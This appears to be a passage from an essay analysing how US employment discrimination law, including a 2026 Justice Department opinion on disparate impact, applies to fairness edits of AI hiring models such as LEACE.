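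Suppose a model makes a decision f(x, z) based on an applicant's features x and group z. If the features reveal the group exactly, then z = g(x) for some function g, and engineers can replace the rule with f(x, g(x)). The new rule never receives the group as an input, but it makes the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues think it should be just as legally suspect.

Features usually reveal a person's group only in part, so a correction that relies on them can treat some people as members of the wrong group. Lipton and colleagues invented a set of 2,000 job applicants in which men had an average of 11 years of experience and women had 5. Past hiring had depended only on experience. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but differed between men and women. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing anyone's sex used hair length as a proxy for it. The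 model helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the original rule would have hired.

They also proved that the most accurate way to reach a chosen selection rate for each group is to give each group its own cut-off, because the employer then accepts the people most likely to succeed within each group. So if a screener counts as an employment test, section 703(l) forbids the most accurate way to equalise results, while the less accurate, indirect ways remain legally uncertain.

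An edit fitted to real applicants can have the same side effect as the hair-length rule. LEACE changes each activation according to how female the text reads, so it treats a woman whose career is typical of men much as it treats a man with that career. A direction found from paired names is less prone to this.

Legal scholars disagree about how courts should approach these methods. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Ho and Xiang expect judges to see many of them as "algorithmic affirmative action" and warn of serious risks under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), Jason Bent asks whether an employer may let an algorithm use race to offset a disparity it would otherwise produce. According to Kim, Bent answers that a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment and so must qualify as lawful affirmative action.

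Kim thinks both start from a wrong premise, because being aware of race is not the same as discriminating. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and engineers remove those ratings from the training data. The engineers had to consider race to do this, but white employees were never entitled to the advantage the biased ratings gave them. The same reasoning supports an edit that removes the effect of a name.

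At the other extreme, Kim expects courts to reject a model that accepts a fixed percentage of each racial group or converts scores by race. Automatically removing features until a disparity disappears falls in between. It is easier to defend if the designers can give a reason for each removal, such as unreliable data, and harder if their only aim was proportional results.

Kim also argues that there is no single correct model, so an applicant can't easily show that a fairness step took anything away. This is less convincing for an edited model, because the unedited version is an obvious baseline and running both versions shows whose decision changed. The employer has a stronger argument that the applicant had no right to the old decision.

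### The Justice Department's three limits

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. It argued that fear of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions, and used New Haven as its main example. To avoid a constitutional conflict, the office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination.

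The office keeps the three steps of a disparate-impact claim but makes each one harder for applicants:

- An applicant must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and must plausibly allege the causal link in the complaint.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diplomas are presumed to be job-related.
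- A proposed alternative must be equally effective, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses.

Duke Power lost *Griggs* over a diploma requirement. The office tries to reconcile its position with the case by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination, such as the company's adoption of a test on the day Title VII took effect. This reading is weak because the Court accepted the finding that there was no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against the company.

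Under the office's approach, the hypothetical employer would have little trouble justifying a model that passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Few edited models would qualify as alternatives. Even a model that lost two points of accuracy, as LEACE did in the biography task, would probably not qualify.

The office also rejects the EEOC's rules on validation studies. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study and 19 for another, and says typical employers find them incomprehensible. That may justify simplifying the rules, but the office goes further and treats validation as more than Title VII requires.

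This would matter a great deal for language models. New Haven's exam survived partly because consultants had studied the job and written questions to match it. Nobody writes a language model's scoring rules, so without a validation study an employer may not know whether the score relates to the job.

### Neutral steps that alter racial balance

In the sentence most relevant to editing, the Office of Legal Counsel states that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". The people discriminated against are the members of whichever group loses places.

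Under this view, an edit that only removes the effect of names should be acceptable, because its purpose is to stop race from affecting the outcome. The office lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be job-related. But the second edit in the example, which engineers strengthened until the ratio reached 0.80, would be intentional discrimination.

The sentence has little legal support. The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision about government actors, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about high school admissions. Neither decides what a private employer may do under Title VII. Read literally, the sentence could make a blind audition illegal if an orchestra introduced it to hire more Black musicians.

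The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, where the plaintiff tries to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial disparity. The office accepts that such a refusal can be a sign of hidden discrimination. But if an employer adopts the alternative because of its smaller disparity, applicants who lose places could quote the office's sentence against the employer. The office doesn't explain how an employer can avoid both accusations. A cautious employer would want another reason for choosing the fairer model, such as better predictions, and would want to have recorded it before anyone sued.

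The office does not apply its three limits to age discrimination, where it sees less of a constitutional problem. It also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

### Responses and legal force

On July 1, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their reply. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which describes an effect, not a motive. They also argue that *Ricci* had already reconciled the two parts of the statute, and that the office relied too heavily on Scalia's solo opinion.

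Their statutory argument is strong, since Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 without requiring intent. The constitutional question is more open. The majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide whether a fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution, and it did not hold that meeting its own strong-basis standard would be enough.

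The former officials also describe disparate-impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated hiring systems for unjustified barriers. They fear the opinion would let employers use screening tools, including AI, without showing that the tools measure what the job requires.

The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as a step towards hiring on merit. Legal scholars and lawyers see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough to end disparate-impact doctrine, because Congress has since written it into Title VII. A challenger would probably have to win on constitutional grounds. The fourteen state attorneys general who issued guidance in September said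 that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable.

The opinion also found the EEOC's affirmative-action rules unlawful. In response, the EEOC voted on June 30 to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual. The guidance had allowed temporary, narrowly tailored plans to remedy discrimination or open up traditionally segregated jobs. An employer might have cited it to defend an edit that equalised results. Husch Blackwell notes that Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allowing some such plans still stand, though the Justice Department's lawyers suggest that later rulings have undermined them.

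The opinion did not withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which were still in effect in late June. If the EEOC rescinds them as planned, the four-fifths rule and the validation requirements would no longer apply, but the three steps in the statute would not change.

Federal agencies customarily follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, but courts don't have to. The opinion also can't stop private lawsuits or state enforcement. Its immediate effect on federal enforcement may be small, because a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims.

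Some employers may still respond by testing less. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned against changing course too much, because courts are unlikely to hear disputes over many of today's decisions before President Trump's term ends. By then a new administration may have resumed enforcing disparate-impact law, and an employer that had stopped testing its model would have few records to defend it with.
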